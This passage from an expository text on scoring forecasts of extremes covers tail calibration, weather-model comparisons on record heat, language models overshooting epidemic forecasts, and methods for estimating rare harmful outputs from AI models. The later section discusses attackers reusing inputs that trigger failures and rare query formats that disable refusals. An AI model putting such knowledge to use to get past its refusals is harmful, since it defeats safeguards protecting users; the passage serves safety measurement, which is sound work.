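Allen and colleagues simulate a risk level that changes from case to case. An ideal forecaster knows the risk level in each case, a second forecaster knows only its long-run distribution, and an extremist knows the level in each case but makes every forecast 40% too large. The first two pass the tail check and the extremist fails. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues scored the same three forecasters with the CRPS. The extremist was about 7% worse than the ideal forecaster, and the second forecaster was 14% worse. The extremist scores better than the second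 forecaster but fails the tail check, so an evaluator needs both measures to see that the extremist has useful information and the second forecaster has well-calibrated tails.

The tail check can also test whether a forecaster uses available information. The evaluator groups cases by something known beforehand, such as the season, and makes a separate plot for each group. In the simulation, Allen and colleagues divided cases into three groups by risk level. The ideal forecaster passed in all three, but the long-run forecaster's errors became obvious. Allen and colleagues suggest ranking forecasters by how much information they can be tested against and still pass, but this method can't rank two forecasters who both fail.

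### Adjusting for scale

A separate problem arises when an evaluator averages scores over places where extremes differ in size. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, so places with larger extremes dominate the average. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues propose a scaled version of the threshold-weighted CRPS. Let $d$ be the distance between two values after replacing anything below the threshold with the threshold, and let $X$ and $X'$ be independent draws from the forecast. The score is

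$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,d(X,y)}{\mathbb{E}\,d(X,X')}+\frac12\log\mathbb{E}\,d(X,X').$$

Dividing by the forecast's spread removes the units, and the logarithm penalizes forecasts that are wider than necessary. As a result, for outcomes above the threshold, a small percentage error in a forecast's scale receives the same penalty however large that scale is.

They tested this on simulated 100-year records of high water in Lake Superior and Lake Michigan-Huron. Levels vary more than twice as much in Michigan-Huron as in Superior. One model had the right spread for Michigan-Huron but was 50% too wide for Superior, and a second model had the lakes reversed. The threshold-weighted CRPS strongly favored the model that was right about Michigan-Huron. The scaled score favored each model about half the time, except at very high thresholds.

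Equal treatment makes sense if each town has built defenses suited to its own lake. It makes less sense for an insurer that pays for damage in both towns, because a 50% error costs more where the losses are larger. The scaled score also penalizes rare events heavily. For the warehouse, it reduces to half the Itakura–Saito score when probabilities are small, so its average is just as noisy.

The negative result still applies, because the scaled score is also a proper score for the whole forecast. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues recommend such scores for predicting large values, not for finding the extreme value index.

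### Scoring only the largest outcomes

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, do get a score to distinguish extreme value indexes, by changing what it is applied to. They take the $k$ largest of $n$ outcomes and divide each by the next largest one after them. If the tail follows a power law, the chance that such a ratio $r$ exceeds $x$ is close to $x^{-1/\gamma}$. The evaluator then scores each candidate index $\gamma$ on how well this Pareto distribution predicts the ratios. With the log score, each ratio contributes

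$$\log\gamma+\Big(1+\frac1\gamma\Big)\log r,$$

and the best $\gamma$ is the average of $\log r$, which statisticians have long used under the name of the Hill estimator.

The method assumes that the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, that the distribution's tail follows a power law, and that $k$ grows with the sample but makes up a shrinking share of it. The threshold then keeps rising as data accumulate, so even a tiny heavy-tailed component eventually accounts for nearly all the outcomes above it. This wouldn't happen with a fixed threshold. In the factory mixture, the heavy-tailed part dominates only above losses of about 12, and the chance of a loss that large is roughly 1 in 80,000. Collecting 50 of them would take about 4 million cases.

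The score is also proper only for the tail, and its main form is proper only for the index. A forecaster who gives every large loss ten times its true probability gets the same score as an honest forecaster with the same index. The theory also doesn't cover forecasts that change from case to case, though simulations gave similar results when the scale of outcomes varied by a factor of two.

In simulations with a true index of 1 and candidates of 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5, the method did not reliably pick the right candidate from 1,000 outcomes. With 100,000 outcomes, it almost always picked the right one for one type of distribution, but for another it did so only when $k$ was a small share of the sample.

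Bladt and Øhlenschlæger also applied it to 1,340 American car-injury claims. Indexes of 0.8 and 1 scored almost the same. With an index of 0.8, claims above a high threshold average five times the threshold, but with an index of 1 their average is infinite.

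## Testing whether a ranking survives a change of score: weather models and language models

In 2026, researchers twice found that changing the score changed which AI systems looked best at forecasting extremes. One case was weather models' forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. The other was language models' forecasts of quantities that grow fast and may then collapse, such as the number of people with measles.

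### Conflicting findings on record weather

Physics-based weather models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, and many now have smaller average errors. Researchers have disagreed about whether they also predict extreme weather better.

*Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024) compares two AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It measures their errors on the most extreme 5% of temperatures and wind speeds in 2020. GraphCast had smaller errors than HRES for heat, cold and wind at most lead times (how far in advance a forecast is made). Pangu-Weather was clearly better than HRES only for heat one to three days ahead.

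Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked instead at records, which they defined as temperatures or winds beyond anything at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately. Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all 2020 weather, but HRES had the smallest errors on the records at nearly every lead time. The AI models underpredicted heat records by more when the records were broken by wider margins. One of the researchers concluded in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

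Both studies chose cases by their outcome, so the forecaster's dilemma can't be the whole reason they disagree. Their extremes also differed. For their global results, Olivetti and Messori took the hottest 5% of values from the whole world, which must include a lot of ordinary weather in hot places, while a record is unusual for its place and month. The studies also used different reference data, meaning the estimates of past weather that stand in for the truth. Olivetti and Messori checked every model against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which most AI models train. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against the European Centre's own operational estimate. (HRES still led when they used one reference for all.)

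Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and tried to avoid it by also scoring each model on the cases in which it had forecast a record. HRES did best on those too, although each model was scored on a different set of cases. HRES also had fewer false alarms than the AI models for any given share of records caught. These results suggest that HRES's lead didn't come only from how they selected cases.

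### One test with three scores

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Aurora. Zhang also led the study of records. The comparison uses forecasts for one to ten days ahead from 708 start times in 2022. All four models started from the same estimate of the weather, and the researchers checked the forecasts against estimates from that same source. The records again came from 1979 to 2017, and the main results cover all land except Antarctica.

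| Score | Cases included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Only records that occurred | HRES generally best at all lead times |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | All | AI models better at longer lead times, HRES worst |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS after recalibration | All | No consistent winner |

The threshold-weighted squared error is Taggart's score for point forecasts, with the record as the threshold. For the last score, Biegert and colleagues turned each point forecast into a distribution, based on what happened after similar forecasts by the same model. On that score, Aurora did best on heat records ten days ahead, and Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES on cold records at medium and long lead times. For wind, the differences between models shrank as the lead time grew.

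Even the first result depends on the region. When Biegert and colleagues added the oceans and Antarctica, Aurora had the smallest error on observed heat records at every lead time.

### Misses and false alarms

Biegert and colleagues also counted how often each model forecast a record and was right. For every 1,000 heat records that occurred on land, their rates work out as follows:

| Model | Records forecast | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
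|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1,521 | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 599 | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 380 | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 366 | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES missed 47% of the heat records, a far smaller share than any AI model, but 990 of its record forecasts (65%) were false alarms. A score calculated only on observed records leaves these out. If misses and false alarms counted equally, HRES would score worse than a forecaster who never predicted a record, just as Finley's tornado forecasts scored worse than never predicting a tornado.

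Misses and false alarms rarely count equally. HRES caught 263 more heat records than Aurora but raised 878 more false alarms. A user who acts on the forecasts as issued should prefer HRES if missing a heat record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For cold and wind, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 2. Many emergency planners would give misses a much higher weight than that. They could also keep Aurora and issue a warning whenever its forecast came within a degree or two of the record, which would catch more records but raise more false alarms.

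The threshold-weighted squared error also has a built-in ratio, but in the opposite direction, because it penalizes a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. Suppose the record is 40 °C. If a model forecasts 38 °C and the temperature reaches 42 °C, the missed record scores 4. If it forecasts 42 °C and the temperature reaches only 38 °C, the false alarm scores 12. Both errors are 4 °C, so the ordinary squared error is 16 for each. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's score for heat, while misses made up 58% of Aurora's.

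Biegert and colleagues warn that this score may not suit users for whom a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm. They add that it also arguably favors the AI models, because these commonly train on squared error. That training teaches them to forecast something close to the mean of the possible outcomes, which this score also rewards. HRES instead calculates one possible future.

They use the same difference to explain why HRES leads on observed records, since a mean rarely reaches a record but a single possible future sometimes does. That can't be the full explanation, because selecting cases by outcome rewards exaggeration, not mere variability. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster's mean had a squared error of 2.12 on the largest 5% of outcomes. A random draw from the same forecaster's distribution would have scored worse, at 2.79. So to lead on records,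 HRES must either exaggerate or contain information that the AI forecasts lack. It clearly exaggerates heat, since it forecast 52% more heat records than occurred. But it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so its lead there needs another explanation.

### Separating miscalibration from discrimination

An average score can be split into three parts:

$$\text{average score}=\text{uncertainty}-\text{discrimination}+\text{miscalibration}.$$

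To calculate uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration, the evaluator scores three sets of forecasts for the same cases. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall average outcome. The evaluator then recalibrates the original forecasts by replacing each one with the average outcome of cases that had similar forecasts, without changing their order. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the overall average. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones.

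Suppose storms occur on 10% of days, and a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a storm before every storm and 10% before every calm day. The Brier score is $0.1\times0.8^2+0.9\times0.1^2=0.073$, and the uncertainty is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. Recalibration turns 20% into 100% and 10% into zero, which gives a perfect score, so the discrimination is 0.09 and the miscalibration is 0.073. A second forecaster who says 10% every day has no miscalibration and no discrimination, and scores 0.09. Their scores are fairly close, but recalibration would make only the first forecaster's score perfect.

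Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted squared error in this way and found that the four models had similar discrimination, with Pangu-Weather's the lowest. The models differed mostly in miscalibration, which grew sharply with lead time for HRES. They therefore had roughly the same information about records and differed mainly in how often they forecast one. However, "miscalibration" here means a departure from the mean, which HRES was not designed to forecast.

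Recalibration makes the comparison fairer but more hypothetical, because it uses the test's own outcomes. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) recalibrated forecasts for 2020 this way, with ERA5 as the reference. After recalibration, GraphCast beat HRES on every type of monthly record at every lead time. They also tried a recalibration that a forecaster could have used in practice, fitting it to 2018 and 2019 and applying it to 2020. With this version, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES mostly held for the top and bottom 1% of values. But the forecasts generally fell further short of their theoretical best as the thresholds became more extreme, probably because there are few past records to learn a correction from.

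### Ensembles, and the choice of truth

Weather services usually run a model many times from slightly different starting points. The resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, gives probabilities, so an evaluator can use proper scores without deciding what a single-number forecast was meant to represent.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics ensemble over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the better AI ensemble, WeatherNext 2, had a Brier score for record heat 24% lower than the physics ensemble's. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every run in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The tail check gave the same ranking. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics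 ensemble predicted and 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted.

The AI ensembles' advantage depended partly on the reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the European Centre's operational estimate contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their lead, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for nighttime records over most land. They then used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither AI model had trained directly. WeatherNext 2 beat the physics ensemble by 10% to 19% on these measurements, so it still led, but by less than the main results suggest.

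The choice of reference data may also help explain HRES's lead on observed cold and wind records in the common test. The thresholds came from ERA5, but the outcomes came from the operational estimate, which the European Centre produces with the same forecasting system as HRES. Where the two datasets consistently differ, as in mountains, the mismatch can create "records" that HRES would reproduce more easily than a model trained on ERA5.

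In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid. To find where an advantage on extremes comes from, they split each score difference between cases with a record and cases without one. For heat two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a threshold-weighted CRPS 21% better than the physics ensemble's, but about 99% of that gain came from cases without a record. On the records themselves, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse. WeatherNext 2 was better mainly because it gave less probability to records that did not occur. That matters to anyone who has to pay for precautions, but it does not mean the model is better at forecasting the heat waves that do occur. The other three AI ensembles improved on the physics ensemble in both kinds of cases.

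They also moved the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the old record. The AI ensembles' advantage on heat grew to between 55% and 62%, largely because the physics ensemble forecast such events 8.3 times too often. But only 28 such events occurred, again counting each grid cell and time separately, and some may belong to the same heat wave. For wind, the results were mixed even at the old record, where the smallest AI model was 29% worse than the physics ensemble.

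Scoring rain forecasts point by point can also penalize a detailed model twice for one error. If the model forecasts a storm of the right size but 20 kilometers from where it occurs, the evaluator counts a false alarm in one place and a miss in the other. A coarse model that forecasts no storm is penalized only for the miss. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* reduces this double penalty by treating all the forecast values around a weather station as equally likely outcomes for that station. The ranking of GraphCast and a detailed American physics model depended on how large an area the evaluators included. With areas of similar size, the physics model was better at extreme rain only at short lead times.

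The good results for heat may not hold for other extremes. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes a US test of forecasts more than two weeks ahead. AI models beat physics models on average, but the AI models made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, which the physics models predicted reasonably well.

### Language models on growth and collapse

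In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable language models could look better or worse at forecasting depending on the score. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculated the rank correlation between capability and forecasting performance, which is +1 if the more capable model always forecasts better and −1 if it always forecasts worse.

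Merrill and colleagues first tested the language models on FreeCiv, an open-source game in which civilizations expand and fight. They let computer players compete, froze each game at some turn, and gave the models a long written report on the state of the world. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Romans' treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. They also forecast quantities such as treasury size, giving the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles.

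On the yes-or-no questions, more capable models had better Brier scores (a correlation of +0.45). On the quantities, they had a better CRPS for the near future (+0.67) but a worse one for the most distant turns (−0.42, 95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). Because the two scores had been applied to different questions, Merrill and colleagues also converted the percentile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts of whether each quantity would exceed its median outcome. For the four quantities that often fall, the same forecasts gave a correlation of +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS.

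The treasury contributed a lot to this, falling by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of games. Without the treasury, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.26, too weak to distinguish from zero with 28 models. More capable models did slightly better on the two quantities that can't fall much, the number of technologies and the overall score.

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure slowed transmission, and then declined. The language models received 60 days of growth as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between capability and the CRPS was −0.62. In a control where the numbers rose in a straight line before dropping, the correlation was +0.61. It was also positive when the drop was permanent, so a drop alone doesn't cause the reversal. Merrill and colleagues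 attribute the reversal to accelerating growth followed by a break, but they did not test accelerating growth that continues.

They then used real measles counts from US states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. The data covered 1,339 seasons, which they didn't select for severity. Given the first 12 weeks of a season, more capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse ones 16 weeks ahead (−0.42). This reversal didn't occur with influenza, probably because flu seasons grow less explosively.

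Merrill and colleagues split the CRPS into scores for individual percentiles to see which part of the forecast was responsible. In the measles data, the correlation for the 90th percentile went from +0.63 at two weeks to −0.44 at 16 weeks. In the game, it went from +0.78 to −0.57. The correlation for the 10th percentile changed little in either case. More capable models had detected the growth and extended it further, so their upper percentiles were far above the actual values once the growth stopped.

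### A few huge overshoots

The CRPS has no upper limit, so one absurd forecast can outweigh hundreds of sensible ones. Suppose a state goes on to have 500 measles cases. One forecaster is certain there will be 1,000, while another gives a 90% chance of exactly 500 and a 10% chance of 1 million.

| Score | Certain of 1,000 | 90% on 500, 10% on 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for "more than 750 cases" | 1 | 0.01 |
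| CRPS of the number of cases | 500 | 9,995 |
| CRPS of its logarithm (base 10) | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The second forecaster does far better on the yes-or-no question and on the logarithmic scale, but its raw CRPS is 20 times worse. A similar effect probably explains much of the measles result. Merrill and colleagues recalculated the Brier score at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes, and more capable models did better at every one. Since the CRPS adds up the Brier scores at all thresholds, the reversal must come almost entirely from case counts above the 90th percentile. At 20 weeks, five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while good models at 16 weeks averaged about 400.

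The more capable models also had better-calibrated 90th percentiles. Averaged over all the models, only 21% of outcomes at 16 weeks fell below the 90th percentile, so the typical measles forecast was too low. A health department that mainly feared being unprepared might reasonably prefer the more capable models, which were less prone to this, provided that someone checked their forecasts for absurd numbers.

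The overshoots are still a fault, and they affect more than a few forecasts. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of the Llama 3.1 model, each with and without the additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The models continued 100 simulated epidemics in populations of at most 1 million. The larger assistant model's average CRPS was about $4\times10^{54}$, so the average is useless here. But its typical forecast was also much worse, with a median CRPS of about 23,000, compared with 680 for the larger raw model and 230 for the smaller assistant model.

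To keep impossible numbers from deciding the ranking, an evaluator can give no weight to thresholds above the state's population, or score the logarithm of the counts instead. Merrill and colleagues recommend the CRPS, the log score or a set of Brier scores at high thresholds. In their measles data, the Brier scores would have revealed the problem only if some thresholds were above the 90th percentile of outcomes.

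Merrill and colleagues' other real examples are weaker evidence, because they were picked with the knowledge that the growth had stopped. These were COVID-19 in 60 countries, house prices in 19 American cities from the end of 2005, and 12 episodes of hyperinflation. The correlations ranged from −0.54 to −0.67. Anyone who extends a trend will do badly on cases chosen because the trend broke. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that these examples can't show how often models fail this way in use.

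The prompts also didn't tell the models what the numbers measured. When Merrill and colleagues added one sentence saying that the measles series showed a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks rose from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and start date made the COVID-19 correlation positive, though that may reflect training data about the pandemic. Context made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize Brazil's prices, but its median still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

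Newer models score well above all 29 on the capabilities index, so the correlations may no longer hold. Most of the models also ran at their lowest reasoning setting on the epidemics and prices. Raising that setting for three of the best models barely changed their long-horizon results on a sample of measles seasons, which suggests that more reasoning alone wouldn't fix the problem.

The finding about scores doesn't depend on which models are current. According to Merrill and colleagues, the main forecasting benchmarks for language models report only yes-or-no or threshold scores. These include ForecastBench, a regularly updated test created by Karger, Tetlock and others. A model could therefore rise on ForecastBench while getting worse at forecasting how large an epidemic might become.

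### A routine for comparing two systems

1. Before seeing any results, choose several scores. One should be unweighted, and one should emphasize the thresholds at which users would act. If the quantity can grow a thousandfold, add a score on a logarithmic scale. Apply them all to the same cases, and repeat the test with a second source of outcomes if the first is only an estimate.
2. Count each system's misses and false alarms, and calculate how much worse a miss would have to be for the preferred system to change.
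3. Recalibrate both systems on earlier data and score them again. If the gap closes, the difference was mostly calibration, and a user with enough past forecasts can correct it. If the gap remains, one system probably has better information.
4. If two scores disagree, find the cases or thresholds responsible. It helps to compare averages with medians, to leave out one group of cases at a time, and to split the difference between cases with and without the event. If the cause turns out to be thresholds that no user would act on, change the weights for the next test, not for this one.
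5. Name a winner only for a particular use. For the heat records of 2022, HRES was the better choice for someone who acted on the forecasts as issued and lost more than 3.3 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm. For someone who lost only twice as much, it was Aurora.

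## Judging forecasts of events that have not happened

Some disasters are too rare, or too far in the future, for anyone to score forecasts of them. By the earlier sample-size calculation, a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity would have to happen about 31 times before a test could reliably tell an honest 1% forecast from "never". Long horizons also weaken the incentive to be accurate. For someone who discounts future money at 5% a year, a $1,000 prize paid in 75 years is worth about $26 today.

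Forecasts of extinction are even harder to judge, because nobody would be left to reward the forecasters who predicted it. Forecasters can collect a prize only if extinction doesn't happen, which is the same as giving it an outcome weight of zero. A forecaster who cares only about the prize should therefore say 0%, even if they believe the chance is 10%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conclude in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Researchers have developed several methods that don't require waiting for the outcome. Some measure how often an AI model fails, and others assess people's judgment about catastrophes.

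### Calculating how often a model fails

An AI model is easier to study than a pandemic because researchers can run it many times. But by the rule of three, even 10,000 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Researchers therefore make the failure more common in the test, then correct the estimated rate to account for the change.

In importance sampling, they draw inputs from an altered distribution $q$ instead of the ordinary distribution $p$. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much likelier its input would have been in ordinary use:

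$$\hat P(\text{failure})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i\text{ causes a failure}\}.$$

Suppose one in a million ordinary inputs causes a failure, and the altered distribution makes each of those inputs 100,000 times as likely. About 100 of 1,000 test runs will fail. Each failure is weighted by 1/100,000, so the estimated failure rate on ordinary inputs is about one in a million.

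The hard part is finding inputs that trigger the rare output. Wu and Hilton tried two ways of altering the input distribution. One favors individual tokens that push the model toward the rare output. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find tokens that have this effect only in combination. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. If the search misses a group of triggering inputs, the estimate will usually be too low. If it finds none, the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu found that this was common for the rarest outputs.

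Wu and Hilton's estimator, QLD, avoids the search. It records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part and counts how many pairs would produce the rare output. Recording 65,536 activations gives about 4.3 billion pairs.

Suppose a failure requires both parts to be unusual, and each is unusual once in a thousand runs. About 65 of the recorded activations will have an unusual first part and about 65 an unusual second part, but probably none will have both. QLD will estimate a failure rate of one in a million. This is correct if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. The true rate is zero if the parts are never unusual together, and it could be hundreds of times higher than the estimate if they often are.

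Multilevel splitting turns one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. It needs a measure of how close a run came to failing. Let $L_1,\dots,L_K$ be increasingly strict levels of closeness, with $L_K$ being failure itself. Then

$$P(L_K)=P(L_1)\times P(L_2\mid L_1)\times\cdots\times P(L_K\mid L_{K-1}).$$

A researcher might start with 1,000 runs, keep the 10% that came closest to failing, and create 1,000 variations of those, all at least as close to failure as the 10% cutoff. The researcher then keeps the closest 10% of the variations and repeats the process. If it takes six steps to reach failure, the estimated probability of failure is $(1/10)^6$, or one in a million. If the variations at each step were independent samples, these 6,000 runs would give a standard error of about 23% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match that.

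Errors multiply across steps, as the probabilities do. If the researcher finds 7% at each of six steps where the true share is 10%, the final estimate is 8.5 times too low. In Parulekar and Liu's version, GA-AMLS, the variations are activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real activations, so a poor fit in the tails distorts every step. They attribute some of the method's most extreme underestimates to this poor fit.

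Those tests concerned single tokens from small models, but researchers have since studied whole responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a given query produces a harmful response. A classifier decides what counts as harmful, so its mistakes affect the estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but periodically shifts effort toward partly written responses that look more likely to end in failure.

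Methods like these need a guide to which partial responses are likely to end in failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that an ideal guide would give the exact chance of failure for each partial response. For a response with no words yet, that chance is the overall failure rate, so building an ideal guide would require already knowing the rate being estimated. Ordinary runs also provide little training data for a guide, since a one-in-a-million failure appears about once in a million runs. An imperfect guide can still help, because it only has to steer the search toward likely failures.

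All these estimates apply to a particular distribution of inputs. An attacker who finds an input that triggers a failure can send it repeatedly, so a failure that was one in a billion in the test becomes common.

### Extrapolating from frequent failures to rare ones

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of queries to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behavior. A query that the model refuses almost every time may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. As users send more queries, the largest of these probabilities is likely to rise.

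To forecast it, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores roughly follow a straight line:

$$\log P(\text{score}>\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. On this line, $-\log p$ for the riskiest query, where $p$ is its elicitation probability, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose $p$ is 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest of 100 queries and 1 in 100 for the riskiest of 1,000. Then $-\log p$ has halved, so the forecast is 1 in 10 for 10,000 queries and about 1 in 3 for 100,000.

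For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the riskiest among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low, and so falsely reassuring, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

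Most of these results concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real responses and looked for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

A deployment can also be risky when each query is very unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

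The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample, but attackers who adapt to the model will violate this assumption. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the line. The tests covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the sample, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think this needs "only slightly more extrapolation" on their graph. That seems too optimistic because, as with scores for tails, a sample can't rule out a rare component that dominates further out in the tail. If one query in ten million has an odd format that disables the model's refusals, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, and the line won't reflect it.

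*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the model instead of the forecasting method. It fine-tunes the model so that its highest risk scores fall closer to the forecast line. A model could meet this goal by becoming more dangerous on some tasks, so the training adjusts the model for a task only if the adjustment lowers that task's risk score.

### Scoring earlier and smaller events

Evaluators can't rerun a pandemic or a war, but they can score forecasts of smaller or earlier events, such as local outbreaks, and trust the best forecasters more on the catastrophe. This works only if those events have much the same causes as the catastrophe and the forecasters' skill lies in judging those causes. Someone who predicts local outbreaks well may be unable to judge whether one could overwhelm every country's hospitals at once.

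Forecasting skill may not carry over to longer horizons either, as Merrill and colleagues found with measles. This caution also applies to claims that AI now matches the best human forecasters. According to *The Copier Line*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies, reported in July 2026 that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024. Even if the claim is right, it applies only to questions that are settled soon enough to score.

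To choose between camps, an evaluator also needs earlier events that they disagree about. Suppose people who worry about a catastrophe give a 30% chance to some warning sign by 2030, and skeptics give it 15%. An observer who found both camps equally credible should give the worried camp a 67% chance of being right if the sign appears and 45% if it doesn't. If both camps had said 20%, the outcome wouldn't help the observer choose between them.

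The Forecasting Research Institute worked with 22 people who disagreed about AI to find questions that would have answers by 2030 and were likely to change their minds the most. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%.

### Predicting another panel's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and rewarding each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully and report its best guess should do the same.

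But forecasters can also win with other strategies. Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three agree. Once they all say 0, none of them gains by changing. If everyone knows that Anna always does the work, only 500 million is stable, provided that everyone who does the work reaches the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, in which case they win the prize for making the same mistake.

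Forecasters who know more than the panel have a reason to hide it. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster who believes a risk is 10%, expects the panel's median to be 1%, and cares nine times as much about matching the panel as about the truth does best by reporting 1.9%. They recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But whoever finds it must persuade enough teammates to move the median.

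Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win a prize for being close to the outcome, another for being close to a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. These are the median scores, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average:

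| Prize for | Median score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Matching the outcome | −0.53 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Lottery | −0.34 |

Matching the panel worked about as well as matching the outcome. But the superforecasters had a reason to be right because they were themselves competing for a prize based on the outcomes, and no panel has that reason on a question about 2100.

The experiment also provides little evidence on whether reciprocal scoring produces honest uncertainty. Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity, and a secondary measure added up the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome, with lower totals being better. This is not a proper score, because it rewards overconfidence. In an example from Karger and colleagues, someone gives percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 75, for a total of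 1,125. Answering 80 five times would have scored 125. The group that tried to match the superforecasters did slightly worse on this measure, but that doesn't show that its uncertainty was less honest.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

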